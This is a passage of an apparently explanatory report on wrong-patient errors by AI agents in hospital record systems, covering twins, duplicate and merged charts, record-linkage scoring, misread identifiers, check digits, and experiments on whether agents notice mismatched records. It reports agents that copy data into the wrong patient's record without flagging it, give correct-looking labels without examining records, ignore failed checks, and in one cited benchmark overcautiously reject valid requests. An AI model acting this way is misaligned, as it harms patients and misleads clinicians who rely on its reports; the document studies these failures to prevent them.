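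The comparison is less useful when the instruction contains the wrong number. *Local integrated investigation pilot 1* (2021), by HSIB, England's healthcare safety investigator, describes a woman taken to an emergency department by ambulance. The emergency operations centre had given her the NHS number of another patient with the same date of birth and a similar name. She kept that number throughout her hospital stay, and staff offered her the wrong medication. The investigation report, published by HSIB's successor, HSSIB, adds that the software did not make clear to staff where a patient's details might be incorrect. An agent there would have found that the number and date of birth matched, and only the difference in name would have signalled the error. An agent should therefore ask about a near match on the name even when the number matches.

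When the identifiers fit two patients, the agent can use context to decide which chart to look at first, such as that of the John Smith who has an appointment today. Before acting in that chart, it needs an identifier from the instruction that rules out the other patient. Suppose one task in a hundred is ambiguous and context picks the right patient nine times in ten. An agent that relied on context alone would then act in the wrong chart in 100 of every 100,000 tasks. That is more than the 76 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders at Montefiore, and the clinicians there corrected those orders themselves, whereas an agent that has settled on the likelier patient has no reason to go back.

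### Twins and newborns with placeholder names

A second identifier helps only as far as it varies independently of the first. Among the 500 namesakes, adding the last four digits of a phone number would reduce the expected number of matching pairs from 4.3 to about 0.0004, if everyone has their own phone. The digits don't help distinguish young twins when the parents give the same number for both, as they usually do. The twins also share a surname, birth date and address, so a match on all four identifiers confirms the family but doesn't show which twin is the patient.

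Newborn twins may not have given names yet. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Multiples Have Higher Risk of Medical Mix-ups in NICU* gives the example of "Wendysboy1" and "Wendysboy2", two brothers whose temporary names differ only in the last character. Adelman's group studied more than 1.5 million orders for 10,819 infants in six newborn intensive care units. A wrong-patient order occurred in one of every seven sets of twins and in one of every three sets of triplets or quadruplets.

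Those proportions are much larger than the rate of 66 per 100,000 orders among multiples because each baby had roughly 140 orders and every set contains at least two babies.

Staff may well miss more wrong-patient orders between twins than between other patients. Two premature brothers of similar weight may both need the same drug, so a nurse may not notice that an order meant for one was placed for the other. Garrod and colleagues list similar surnames, similar ages and nearby beds among the factors that make wrong-patient orders more likely, and twins in intensive care can have all three.

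An agent choosing between siblings should therefore give no weight to surname, birth date or address. It needs the MRN and the complete name, including the number at the end. If the instruction asks for a test for "Wendysboy" and gives neither the MRN nor the number, the agent has to ask which baby is meant, because picking the most likely row would be little better than guessing at random. The re-entry check from Adelman's trial can also fail for older twins such as Jack and James Smith, who have the same initials, gender and age.

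The researchers advise hospitals to replace the temporary name as soon as the parents have chosen a name. This removes the similarity, but it can cause a new problem on the day of the change. Suppose a physician writes an instruction for Wendysboy1 in the morning, and by the afternoon the baby's chart is under the name Daniel. A search for "Wendysboy" now returns only his brother's chart. An agent that treats a single result as proof of identity would place the order for the wrong twin.

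### Two charts for one person

Duplicates usually begin at registration, when staff fail to find the existing chart and open a new one. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* reports that about 5 to 10 percent of hospital records are duplicates, and that human error at registration causes up to 92 percent of them. *Federating patients identities* estimates a rate of about 9 percent in a French database of 359,339 files on rare diseases. *Record linkage for Routinely Collected Health Data* (Mutemaringa, Heekes and colleagues, 2022) reports that the rate in South Africa's Western Cape fell from about 16.8 percent in 2015 to 9.6 percent in 2020.

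AHIMA, the American association for health information management, recommends a target of 1 percent. Organisations are hard to compare because they can count matches in different ways. A bill that reached the US Senate in August 2026, which AHIMA (2026) supports, would set a standard way to measure match rates.

When two charts belong to the same patient, opening only one can be unsafe because the other may contain an important allergy or earlier result. PCSE's *About Duplicates*, guidance from the organisation that handles registration for English general practices, describes a patient whose history was divided between two NHS numbers. Clinicians who saw only part of it issued incorrect prescriptions and made referrals late. In another case, social services were not alerted when a parent moved children, because the safeguarding flags were attached to the original number.

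Patients with duplicate records also fare worse in hospital, although the reason is uncertain. A study of 12 American hospitals, summarised by BMJ Group in February 2026, compared 1,698 patients who had duplicate records with 4,388 similar patients who didn't. Of the patients with duplicates, 11 percent died in hospital, compared with 2.5 percent of the others. After further adjustment, their odds of death were still almost five times as high. The researchers suggest that clinicians miss information or lose time moving between charts. It is hard to attribute such a large difference to the charts alone, because patients who arrive too ill to give their details are probably more likely both to get a second chart and to die. The researchers also couldn't account for the number of diagnoses each patient had.

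An agent often can't tell from the screen whether two similar records belong to one patient or two. *Comparing record linkage software programs and algorithms using real-world data* examined 30,536 pairs of inpatient and outpatient records that agreed on first name, last name, birth date and gender. In 809 pairs, the MRNs did not match. Reviewers looked at 86 of these pairs and concluded that each probably belonged to one person, in most cases someone with two different MRNs. *The Data-Adaptive Fellegi-Sunter Model for Probabilistic Record Linkage* used a sample of 15,000 pairs of newborn registrations, and 46.9 percent of the pairs belonged to two different babies. Those pairs could agree on as little as a telephone number, so the two results are not directly comparable. They do suggest that matching details are much better evidence of a single patient for adults than for babies.

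Even when the agent is right about a duplicate, it should not combine the charts. For *Duplicate Medical Records in the Inpatient Setting, Perceptions and Experiences*, DeMey, Keniston and colleagues interviewed 15 staff at University of Colorado Hospital, where up to 10 percent of inpatients may have duplicate charts. Combining two charts there can delete active orders, which staff must re-enter by hand, and it temporarily restricts access to the chart. Some staff thought losing orders was more dangerous than leaving the duplicate alone. They also said the EHR's duplicate markers were easy to miss, so an agent can help by reporting the pair to records staff, who can then combine the charts when the patient has few active orders.

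### Two people in one chart

Weatherford and colleagues note that matching software may fail to find a patient's existing record and so create a duplicate, or may match the patient to somebody else's record. In the second case, two people's data start to accumulate in one chart.

People make the same mistake. PCSE's *About Confusions* describes a receptionist registering a new patient in Manchester. The receptionist searched the national database, found a "Mr. Patient" born on 12 March 1985 and selected the first match. The receptionist had compared the name and date of birth, and both were correct, but the record belonged to a man in Birmingham. A week later the Manchester patient received a prescription for asthma, which he didn't have. In the second week the practice noticed that his record contained notes and immunisations from Birmingham.

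An identity check cannot detect a merged chart, because the name, birth date and number in the banner all match. The evidence is contradictions in the chart's contents, such as two home towns in the same year, two blood groups, or an operation on an organ the patient no longer had. An agent that finds such contradictions has to stop, even if its task is only to read the chart. In the potassium example, the latest value might belong to the other man, and a dose calculated from it would be wrong for the patient named in the banner.

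Cegedim's *PDS Confused Local Records*, a help page for general practice software, describes a warning that appears when someone opens a chart known to be mixed. The chart is then disconnected from the national database until staff resolve the problem. An agent should never close this kind of warning to continue its task.

Separating the data typically takes 10 weeks, according to PCSE's *Confusions*, while several organisations check the details and may have to contact the patients. In one of PCSE's cases, four hours after the national office had separated two patients, a practice registered one of them again under the other's number and mixed their records a second time. An agent that keeps patients' numbers in its notes between sessions could make the same mistake. After a correction, it should discard the old number and look the patient up again.

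### How matching software scores a pair of records

Hospitals use software to find duplicates and link records from different systems. Much of it follows the Fellegi-Sunter model, published in 1969. For each field, the model uses two probabilities: m, the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and u, the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. Agreement adds log₂(m/u) to the score, and disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is negative. Agreement on a rare detail therefore counts for more than agreement on a common one. The values below are invented but plausible.

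| Field | m | u | Added if it agrees | Added if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given name | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Date of birth | 0.95 | 1/29,200 | +14.8 | −4.3 |
| Address | 0.80 | 0.0001 | +13.0 | −2.3 |

If a woman has married, changed her surname and moved house since her last visit, her old and new records agree only on given name and birth date, for a total of about 15. The records of twin children who live together agree on everything except given name, for a total of about 31, so the software would rate the twins' records as a far better match than the woman's two records.

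The error comes from adding the scores for each field, which is correct only if the fields vary independently among different people. Twins share a surname, a birth date and an address because they were born into the same family at the same time, but the total treats these matches as three independent pieces of evidence that the records belong to one person. Developers can correct for this, for example by having a person review any pair of records with the same birth date and address but different given names.

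A hospital then sets two limits. The software links pairs above the upper limit, leaves those below the lower limit apart and sends those in between to human reviewers. Moving the limits closer together would send fewer pairs to reviewers but produce more wrongly merged charts, more duplicates or both. Reviewers can do better than the software because they can get information found in neither record. In PCSE's cases, they asked for previous addresses, place of birth and other names the patient had used.

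An agent with a name and an MRN has fewer fields to compare than the matching software does. If the MRN is missing or doesn't match the name, the agent's match is uncertain too, and the obvious person to ask is whoever wrote the instruction.

### When the list hides the difference or moves it

Even an instruction that identifies only one patient can fail if the list doesn't show the detail that distinguishes that patient. For example, twin sisters Maria and Marta Garcia-Hernandez might appear in a list whose name column has room for 21 characters. Both rows would read "Garcia-Hernandez, Mar" and show the same birth date. If the list has no MRN column, the two rows are identical on screen, and an agent that reads every character correctly still has no basis for choosing. Zooming in on the screenshot doesn't help, because the missing letters aren't in the image.

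The agent can widen the column, search by MRN, or open one of the charts and read the full name in the banner before doing anything else. If it has opened the wrong sister's chart, it should close that chart and open the other. Opening the wrong chart exposes some private information unnecessarily, so searching by MRN is better when the instruction provides one.

Patients with long or double surnames are more likely to have this problem. In *Experiences of Latinos with limited English proficiency with patient registration systems*, patients reported that staff had registered them under only one of their two surnames and then could not find their records. One had been given another person's file and noticed only when they saw the wrong date of birth.

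A list can also change after the agent has read it. Suppose an emergency department's list puts the most recently updated patient at the top. The agent takes a screenshot and finds John Smith, with the right MRN, in the fourth row. In the few seconds before it clicks, a laboratory result arrives for a patient further down the list. That patient moves to the top, and John Smith moves down to the fifth row. The agent clicks the fourth row and opens the chart of the patient who used to be third.

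Better reading or more precise clicking would not have prevented this. Taking a fresh screenshot just before the click shortens the time in which the list can change but doesn't eliminate it. Sorting by name makes the rows less likely to move, though a new arrival can still shift them. Searching by MRN leaves no other patient to click on. In every case, the agent should compare the banner with the original instruction after the chart opens, because its own record of the step will wrongly show that it clicked on John Smith.

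## Misread characters in patient identifiers

Comparing the banner with the instruction helps only if the agent reads both correctly. In the sample task, the MRN 10482207 arrives as text, so the agent can type it into the search box without reading an image. It has to read an image when it picks a row from a list, checks the banner, or receives the order as a picture, such as a faxed referral.

An agent that misreads a fax searches for the wrong number, and one that misreads the patient banner may reject the right chart, which wastes time, or accept the wrong one. Suppose an agent is looking for John Smith, MRN 10482207, and opens the chart of another John Smith, MRN 10462207. If it misreads the 6 as an 8, both the name and the number will seem to match, and it will accept the wrong chart.

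### Why characters look alike

Confusable characters, such as O and 0, S and 5, B and 8, or I, l and 1, look alike on screen. The typeface is one cause. *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (Khan, Ab Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes capital I, lowercase l and the digit 1 as visually indistinguishable in Arial and Calibri. The 1 does have a small flag at the top in both typefaces, but losing a few pixels is enough to remove it. Neighbouring characters can also merge, so that "rn" looks like "m" and "13" looks like "B".

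Small screenshots lose the details that distinguish similar characters. On a standard 96-pixel-per-inch display, digits in 9-point type are about 8 or 9 pixels tall. If the agent's software halves the screenshot's dimensions to reduce computation, the digits shrink to about 4 pixels, and the opening that distinguishes a 6 from an 8 is at most about one pixel wide. Image compression then blurs the edges.

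Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, tested a security method that turns untrusted text into images before a model reads it. GPT-5.4 mini read substantially worse when the text was 12 points, so they settled on 16.

The third cause is the model itself. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, predicts each piece of its output partly from the image and partly from what usually comes next. This helps with a smudged word but causes errors when an unusual string is correct. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the typo "prbolem", which such models often return as "problem".

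An MRN has no usual spelling for a model to restore. But an agent checking a banner already has the expected MRN in its instructions, which could bias it towards reading a match. Lee and colleagues did not give their models an expected string, so their results don't show how strong this bias is.

### Ambiguous, unreadable and confidently misread characters

| Character | What the image contains | What the agent can notice | What helps |
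|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Two readings fit the pixels, such as I and l in Arial | It can list both readings | Testing each reading against the number format and the EHR |
| Unreadable | A blurred, cropped or covered shape | Something is missing | A clearer image or another source for the number |
| Confidently misread | Enough detail for the correct reading | Nothing looks wrong | A check that doesn't rely on the same reading |

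He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, trained a model to read documents such as identity cards and prescriptions by copying clear characters, marking those that were partly hidden but still recognisable to a person, and leaving a space for those that nobody could identify. The trained model scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, now an old model, on a measure of accuracy without invented text.

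An agent could follow the same rule and write "1048?207" when one digit is unreadable. Software can easily refuse to search for a number containing a question mark, but it would accept eight digits even if one was a guess. Models don't reliably leave such gaps on their own. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026) tests whether models notice that a question about an image has no valid answer. It describes confident but unsupported answers when the text is unreadable, as well as overcautious models that reject valid requests.

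Confident misreadings are harder to deal with because the model reports no uncertainty. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tested a model on naming letters in images with several panels. With the full alphabet, it was right 98.0 percent of the time. In 61 percent of the errors, it named a letter that appeared nowhere in the image, most often by reading Q as O, J as A, L as I or P as D.

The researchers also tracked the parts of the model that show where in the image it is looking. In 97.6 percent of those errors, the model was looking at the correct panel. Telling an agent to look more carefully at the MRN may therefore do little, since it can look in the right place and still misread a letter.

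### How often models misread identifiers

No study discussed here measured how often an agent misreads MRNs in a live EHR. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had ten models each copy out up to 60 clean pages of black text on white. They separately scored strings that contained a digit, an "@" or a web address prefix, counting each as correct only if every character was right.

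| Model | All words copied correctly from images | Strings with digits, "@" or web prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99.5% | 97.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.4% | 92.7% |
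| GPT-5.4 nano | 97.2% | 92.5% |

When the same ten models received the pages as text, they copied all of these strings correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied more than 99 percent of words correctly but got about one in fourteen of the identifier-like strings wrong, so a good overall score doesn't guarantee accurate identifiers. Newer models probably do better, but a hospital may choose a small, cheap model for routine clerical work.

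Many of the errors were in long runs of digits. GPT-5.4 mini dropped a zero from a bank account number with six zeros in a row, and Grok 4.3 added two. MRNs are usually shorter, so these errors should be less common with them. Substitutions are more relevant to an eight-character MRN. In a separate test on airline records, Claude Haiku 4.5 read the code "WUNA5K" as "WUNASK". *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error in real business documents, where an older model read the material number "KL-840I" as "KL-8401".

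Lee and colleagues studied rewriting directly. They took 1,455 pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5 percent of the characters and rendered the result as clean images. Fifteen systems then transcribed the images. Some were vision-language models and others were traditional optical character recognition (OCR) programs.

When the altered English words contained look-alike letters, the share of wrong words rose by 0.45 and 0.72 percentage points for the two traditional programs, 1.98 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 6.77 points for the small model InternVL3.5-4B. It rose by only 0.23 points for Gemini 3 Flash, less than for either traditional program, so vision-language models don't inevitably rewrite text. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) reports that all five vision-language models strayed further from altered Ancient Greek and Arabic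 text than traditional OCR did.

GPT-5.4 mini misread only 3.4 percent of the scrambled words. In 24 percent of those errors it restored the original word, which amounts to fewer than one in a hundred scrambled words. The OCR model olmOCR-2 restored the original in 59 percent of its errors, and the traditional programs never did.

Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, to read one highlighted word at a time. When some letters had been replaced with look-alikes, the model gave the original word 6.0 percent of the time. The strings of random letters are most relevant to an MRN, because the model has no familiar word to substitute. It never restored the original word from these, but it copied only 76.2 percent of them exactly, compared with 96.4 percent of normal words.

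About 4 percent of its answers to altered words were unrelated to the highlighted word. Most of these were prominent words from elsewhere on the page. The equivalent mistake in a patient list would be to report another patient's number, though this experiment did not include lists.

Real product codes gave a similar result. In 150 documents with ten-character codes such as "B0CNSR37BD", models that read the page images directly had a median F1 score of 68.6 percent. This score combines the share of codes a system finds with the share of its reported codes that are correct. When an OCR system transcribed the page first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the codes out of the text, the median was 93.5 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models that read directly were all small and one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, reached 93.8 percent without a separate OCR step.

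Khan and colleagues ran three OCR programs on random strings in ten typefaces to see which characters were misread. Visual similarity accounted for 41.2 percent of recognition failures, and confusion between numbers and letters for a further 23.9 percent. The most common single error was reading a capital I as 1, l or a vertical bar. The percentages are shares of the failures and don't show how often a program fails. They also depend on the strings, since a hospital whose MRNs contain only digits has no letters to confuse with numbers.

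AI agents can misread characters even when they are all digits. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent agents on 70 questions from scanned US Treasury records, three times each. Every answer was a single number. Misread digits caused 36 percent of the 1,269 failures, more than any other problem. The agents most often confused 8 with 6 or 9.

Misread digits affected 7 percent of answers from clear scans and 56 percent from very blurry ones. An EHR screen is normally sharper than a clear scan of an old ledger, so an agent reading a banner should have an error rate below 7 percent. The rate for a poor fax of a referral could be closer to that of the very blurry scans.

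### Why a second reading may repeat the mistake

Comparing readings from two models can catch a misread medical record number (MRN), but both models can misread the same blurred 8 as a 6. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. In that case, two models that each misread 5 percent of MRNs would both misread the same one only 0.25 percent of the time, and they would rarely choose the same wrong digits.

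In the Treasury test, 62 percent of the wrong numbers came from more than one agent. One question depended on a faint 8, and 16 of the 30 attempts gave the same wrong answer, with a 6 in place of the 8, while 11 were correct. The most common answer was wrong on 20 of the 70 questions, so a majority vote could have solved at most 50, although 68 were solved in at least one attempt.

The 62 percent figure is higher than the rate at which any particular pair of agents would agree, because each agent had nine others it could match. Some shared answers came from mistakes other than misread digits. All the agents used the same hosted service to turn scans into text, so one error there could affect every agent. A hospital would have the same problem if two models received the same shrunken screenshot.

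Asking the same model to read the identifier again is even less useful, because it can repeat its error. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, had a small vision-language model list the elements on screens of simulated Chinese-language phone apps. When it misread an element in one attempt at a task, it misread the same element in another attempt 73.2 percent of the time. If its errors had been independent, the figure would have been 30.9 percent. When it misread the same piece of text twice, it gave the same wrong reading 98.9 percent of the time.

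Some of that repetition comes from the setup, because the simulator draws repeated screens identically and the model always gave its most likely output. With some randomness in the output, errors still recurred 61.1 percent of the time, compared with an expected 29.8 percent. Most of the misreadings were elements the model missed entirely, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to MRNs, though the tendency to repeat a mistake probably does carry over.

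A better second check uses a different source or a different method. The agent could compare the banner with the FHIR record, which supplies the MRN as text. It could also use small classifiers like those of Khan and colleagues, each of which chooses between two look-alike characters. Across all their runs, the classifiers corrected 765 of 876 look-alike errors and introduced 18 new ones. For an MRN, treating a disagreement as a warning would be safer than letting the classifier change the number. The classifier would still be unable to distinguish two characters with identical shapes.

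Ordinary software should also do the comparison. When Tambi and colleagues gave an AI model the correct numbers and had it grade the Treasury answers, it accepted 32 wrong answers, most of them one digit off. It is safer to have one model transcribe the banner without seeing the instruction, so that the expected MRN can't influence its reading, and to have a short program compare the transcribed MRN with the one in the instruction.

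An exact comparison can be too strict when letters from different alphabets look the same. Shen and colleagues describe a model that returned the "MHX" in a product code as three Greek letters. The program should convert such letters to the hospital's own alphabet before it compares them, or it will report a mismatch that people can't see on screen.

### Settling one doubtful character

Suppose a faxed referral asks for a potassium test for John Smith, and the second character of the MRN could be 0 or O. If the hospital's MRNs contain only digits, the character must be 0 and the MRN is 10482207. The agent should get this rule from the hospital rather than infer it from a few examples, because some MRNs, such as S0789363, start with a letter. A rule for each position is more useful for those MRNs. If the first character is always a letter and the rest are always digits, the first character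 in this example must be S rather than 5, and the second must be 0 rather than O.

If the identifier format allows letters in any position, a character that could be a zero or a letter O leaves the agent with two candidates, such as 10482207 and 1O482207. The agent can search for both without opening either chart. If neither exists, it has probably misread another character, or the number comes from another organisation. If both exist, the agent cannot tell from the number alone which is right. A name or birth date from the referral may rule one out, but if both charts belong to a John Smith and the referral gives no other details, the agent has to ask.

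If only one of the two readings matches a chart, that reading is more likely to be right, but not certain. The intended patient may have no chart in this EHR, and the misread number may belong to someone else. How likely this is depends on how many of the possible numbers the hospital has assigned. Suppose both readings looked equally likely at first, and 2 percent of referrals carry a number that has no chart in this EHR.

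If the hospital has assigned half of the possible numbers, a single hit is the wrong patient in 2 percent of cases. If it has assigned 90 percent, this rises to about 16 percent: (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1). So the agent should still compare the name and birth date with those on the referral.

The lookup quickly becomes less useful as the number of doubtful characters grows. Three characters with two possible readings each give eight candidate numbers. If the hospital has assigned half of the possible numbers, then on average three or four of the seven wrong candidates will belong to other patients.

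### What a check digit catches

A format rule can't separate a 6 from an 8, since both are digits. A check digit often can. It is an extra digit calculated from the others, so that most misread numbers no longer fit their own last digit. The NHS number has one. In the sample number 943 476 5919, the first nine digits are multiplied by weights from 10 down to 2:

| Digit | 9 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
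|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Product | 90 | 36 | 24 | 28 | 42 | 30 | 20 | 27 | 2 |

The products add up to 299, which leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 11. Subtracting 2 from 11 gives 9, which matches the last digit. (If the subtraction gives 11, the check digit is 0, and if it gives 10, the number isn't valid.)

If the agent reads the 6 as an 8, it gets 943 478 5919. The sixth product rises from 30 to 40 and the sum to 309. Dividing 309 by 11 leaves a remainder of 1, and subtracting that from 11 gives 10, so the number fails the check.

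The check catches every misreading of a single digit. The error changes the sum by the difference between the correct and misread digits, multiplied by the weight. Both numbers are between 1 and 10, and because 11 is prime, their product is never a multiple of 11. The check also catches any swap of two different digits, for the same reason.

A number with two misread digits can still pass the check. If the agent also reads the 1 as a 7, it gets 943 478 5979. The sum is 321 and the remainder is 2 again, so the number passes. About one in eleven numbers with several random errors will pass. A number can also pass when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. If the fifth and sixth digits are both 6 and the model reads both as 8, the sum rises by 2 × 6 + 2 × 5 = 22, which is a multiple of 11, so the remainder stays the same.

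A failed check doesn't show which digit is wrong. Eight valid NHS numbers differ from 943 478 5919 in one digit, including the correct one. The agent should go back to the source instead of choosing the correction that seems most natural.

An agent may also ignore a failed check. The totals in the Treasury tables worked much like check digits, and in 30 failed replies the agent's calculation pointed to the right figure, but the agent still reported the wrong one printed on the page. Software that refuses to search for an invalid number prevents the agent from going ahead with it.

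A check digit cannot detect a correctly read number that belongs to the wrong patient. The wrong NHS number in HSIB's investigation would have passed the check, because it was another patient's valid number. Many local MRNs may not have a check digit to catch misread characters, because the organisation that assigns them decides whether to include one.

### Making identifiers easier to read

An organisation designing new identifiers can leave out the characters that cause most of the confusion. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* reports that after Q, O, I, L and J were removed from the images, the model's accuracy rose from 98.0 to 98.9 percent, which eliminated almost half of its errors.

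Identifiers can leave out the letters that look like digits without becoming longer. Dropping O, I, L, S, B and Z from the 36 letters and digits leaves 30 characters. Five of these give 30⁵, or 24.3 million, combinations, while seven digits give only 10 million. Some misreadings also become harmless, because software can safely change an O to a 0. A check character is still worth adding, because 6, 8 and 9 can be mistaken for one another. A hospital with identifiers already in use will find the change difficult, since its old numbers are on years of letters, labels and records in other systems.

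Changing the typeface on screen is easier. A slash through the zero and a curved foot on the l help the model distinguish them from similar characters. The results of Khan and colleagues suggest testing a typeface with the actual model before adopting it. Two of their OCR programs read 92.1 percent of characters correctly in Times New Roman, while the third read 73.7 percent, its worst result. All three did badly with OCR Extended, a typeface made for machine reading.

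Small differences between typefaces in that study mean little. Every accuracy figure before correction is a multiple of 1/38, which suggests that each typeface was tested on about 38 characters, so a gap of 2.6 percentage points may come from a single character. Larger type and full-size screenshots are safer choices, and an agent can often zoom in on the banner.

Developers can also train a model on the screens it will read. Xu and Wang trained theirs on about 2,000 screenshots paired with the correct text. Agents then completed 80.9 percent of new tasks, compared with 55.6 percent when the same number of screenshots were used to train the part that chooses actions. On apps left out of the training, the model made fewer reading errors, but the agents didn't measurably complete more tasks. A hospital would probably need screenshots from its own EHR, and the training would have to cover many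 different MRNs so that the model doesn't just memorise screens.

The most dependable remedy is for the agent to read the screen's underlying text instead of an image. Before that training, agents that had practised on text completed 87.5 percent of tasks when given the exact text of the screen and 43.0 percent when given half-size screenshots. An agent can get the text through FHIR, from the underlying web page or by copying the MRN field to the clipboard. This may be impossible when the EHR runs on a remote desktop that sends only images. The text will also contain any mistake a clerk made when typing the number.

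Even when the MRN is available as text, the model shouldn't retype it. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini to repeat pages of program code that it had received as text, it got 96.8 percent of the words right. Software can copy the number from the instruction to the search box, so the model has no opportunity to alter it.

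## Whether AI agents notice that the patient is wrong

An agent can receive every identifier correctly and still act in the wrong chart if it doesn't compare them and stop when they disagree. A search of published research found only one experiment that directly tested whether agents do this. Other studies looked at related behaviour, such as whether agents finish clinical tasks or act on guesses.

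### An experiment with altered records

*Clinical Agents Don’t Care*, a preprint from October 2025, tested six models on clerical work. Each model had to copy diagnosis codes from the header of each emergency department visit into the patient's record, using two tools, Extract and Store. The visits came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified patient data. If a model was unsure, it could record "UNKNOWN" or abstain.

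Each batch contained ten records from one patient. The researchers left some batches unchanged and altered one record in each of the others. They replaced the record's whole header with another patient's, changed one digit of the MRN or shifted the patient's age. An agent that compared the ten records in an altered batch would have found one that disagreed with the other nine.

| Change to one record | Flagged by GPT-4.1 | Flagged by GPT-4.1-nano | Flagged by GPT-5-chat |
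|---|---|---|---|
| Header from another patient | 17.4% of runs | 4.4% | never |
| One digit of the MRN | never | under 1% | never |
| Age | never | under 1% | never |

The other three models rarely abstained either. In most runs with a swapped header, the agent copied the code and continued. *Clinical Agents Don’t Care* calls this "misbinding", because the code is correct but attached to the wrong person.

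GPT-4.1's 17.4 percent probably reflects real detection. If the model had been writing "UNKNOWN" at random, it would have done so about as often when a digit or age was changed, but it never did in those cases.

Those zeros are unlikely to be due to chance, because the six models made 1.2 million tool calls. If each record took one call to Extract and one to Store, that is 60,000 batches of ten records, or 2,500 for each model in each of the four conditions. If 2,500 independent runs produced no detections, the true rate would be below about 0.12 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The actual number of runs may differ, and repeated runs on the same records aren't fully independent, but the detection rate must have been very low.

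GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, but it gave no response in 12.6 percent of cases. Some of those missing responses may have kept a wrong code out of a record by accident, but no one would have learned from them that two patients' data were mixed.

*PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with agents that search a patient's chart and label a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. An agent whose search fails can give the correct label, "insufficient evidence", without examining the relevant records. A test of identity checks should therefore record whether the agent stopped and why.

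### Whether copying codes is a fair test

The agents could record "UNKNOWN", but the task as described included no instruction to compare the patient's details. The experiment therefore measures whether agents check identity without a reminder. This matters in hospitals because a clinician who asks for a potassium test seldom adds an instruction to check the patient banner first.

The same models might do much better if someone told them to compare the MRNs. Comparing two short strings of text is easy for a language model, and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested copied identifiers without error when given them as text. GPT-4.1 could probably have found the changed digit if it had compared the two numbers.

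The task in the experiment gave agents little reason to notice a wrong patient, because they could copy the codes correctly without reading the MRN or the age, and they could compare a record only with the other nine. An agent with an order for John Smith, MRN 10482207, has to use the name or the number at least once to find the chart, and it has an exact number to compare with the banner. Both differences should make a mismatch easier to detect. But once the chart is open, the agent can fill in the order form without reading the banner.

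The swapped headers may also have lacked a name, the detail a person would probably notice first. MIMIC-IV contains no real names, so the headers included names only if the researchers invented them.

Some of the alterations are better tests than others. A header from another patient is plainly wrong. A changed digit in the MRN could be a typing error in the right patient's record, or the visit could belong to someone else. Storing the code without comment is a mistake either way, because somebody has to find out which. The shifted age is harder to judge because people get older between visits, so an agent might be right to ignore a difference of a year or two. An agent's failure to flag the age means little unless the shift was too large for the dates of the visits to explain.

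A comparison with humans would help readers interpret the figures. A clerk copying codes from ten visits could also easily miss one changed digit, but would probably notice if an entire header came from another patient.

The age of the models is the most serious limitation. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-chat in 2025, and its current models are several generations newer. A search found no repeat of the experiment on newer models, so 17.4 percent is a poor estimate of what a hospital would see today. A repeat could include a second set of runs that explicitly instruct the models to compare the MRNs. If detection rose sharply, that would mean the models originally failed because they did not compare the MRNs, rather than because they could not recognise the mismatch.

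### Agents that work through the screen

Yu and colleagues treat patient identity as one of five safety dimensions in their test of clinical software. They ran 23 agents on 432 tasks each and recorded no critical violations, such as an action on the wrong patient, in 9,936 attempts.

They warn against citing this as evidence of safety, because most agents got stuck before reaching a screen where they could do harm. Each attempt had a limit of 30 steps, and even the two best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, ran out of steps in about 43 percent of their attempts.

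The results from OpenEMR, the only real EHR in the test, are especially uninformative about wrong-patient errors. The 23 agents made 552 attempts there, and the published success rates correspond to ten completed tasks. All ten were in the easiest group, which involves a single step of navigation or reading, so no agent completed an OpenEMR task that required writing to a chart.

The patients were also easy to tell apart. OpenEMR contained only James Wilson, Maria Garcia, Robert Chen, Sarah Johnson and Michael Thompson, who had different first names, surnames and birth dates. An agent that reached the order form was unlikely to have mistaken one patient for another.

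The checking program recorded 53 major violations, all by open-source models, and 15 of them were in OpenEMR. Clicking a patient's row without confirming the choice counts as a major violation, so some of the 15 may be skipped identity checks. Yu and colleagues break the violations down by type of software rather than by safety dimension, so the number of skipped checks is unknown.

Newer models do much better. *MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated hospital EHR with 15,739 tasks from 17 existing sources, including the test set of Jiang and colleagues. The agents work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard and have up to 100 turns per task. On a sample of about 30 of Jiang's tasks, GPT-6.1 Terra completed all, Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 96.7 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 90 percent. Longer workflows remain difficult. GPT-6.1 Terra completed only 10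 percent of those that combine chart review, treatment decisions and documentation.

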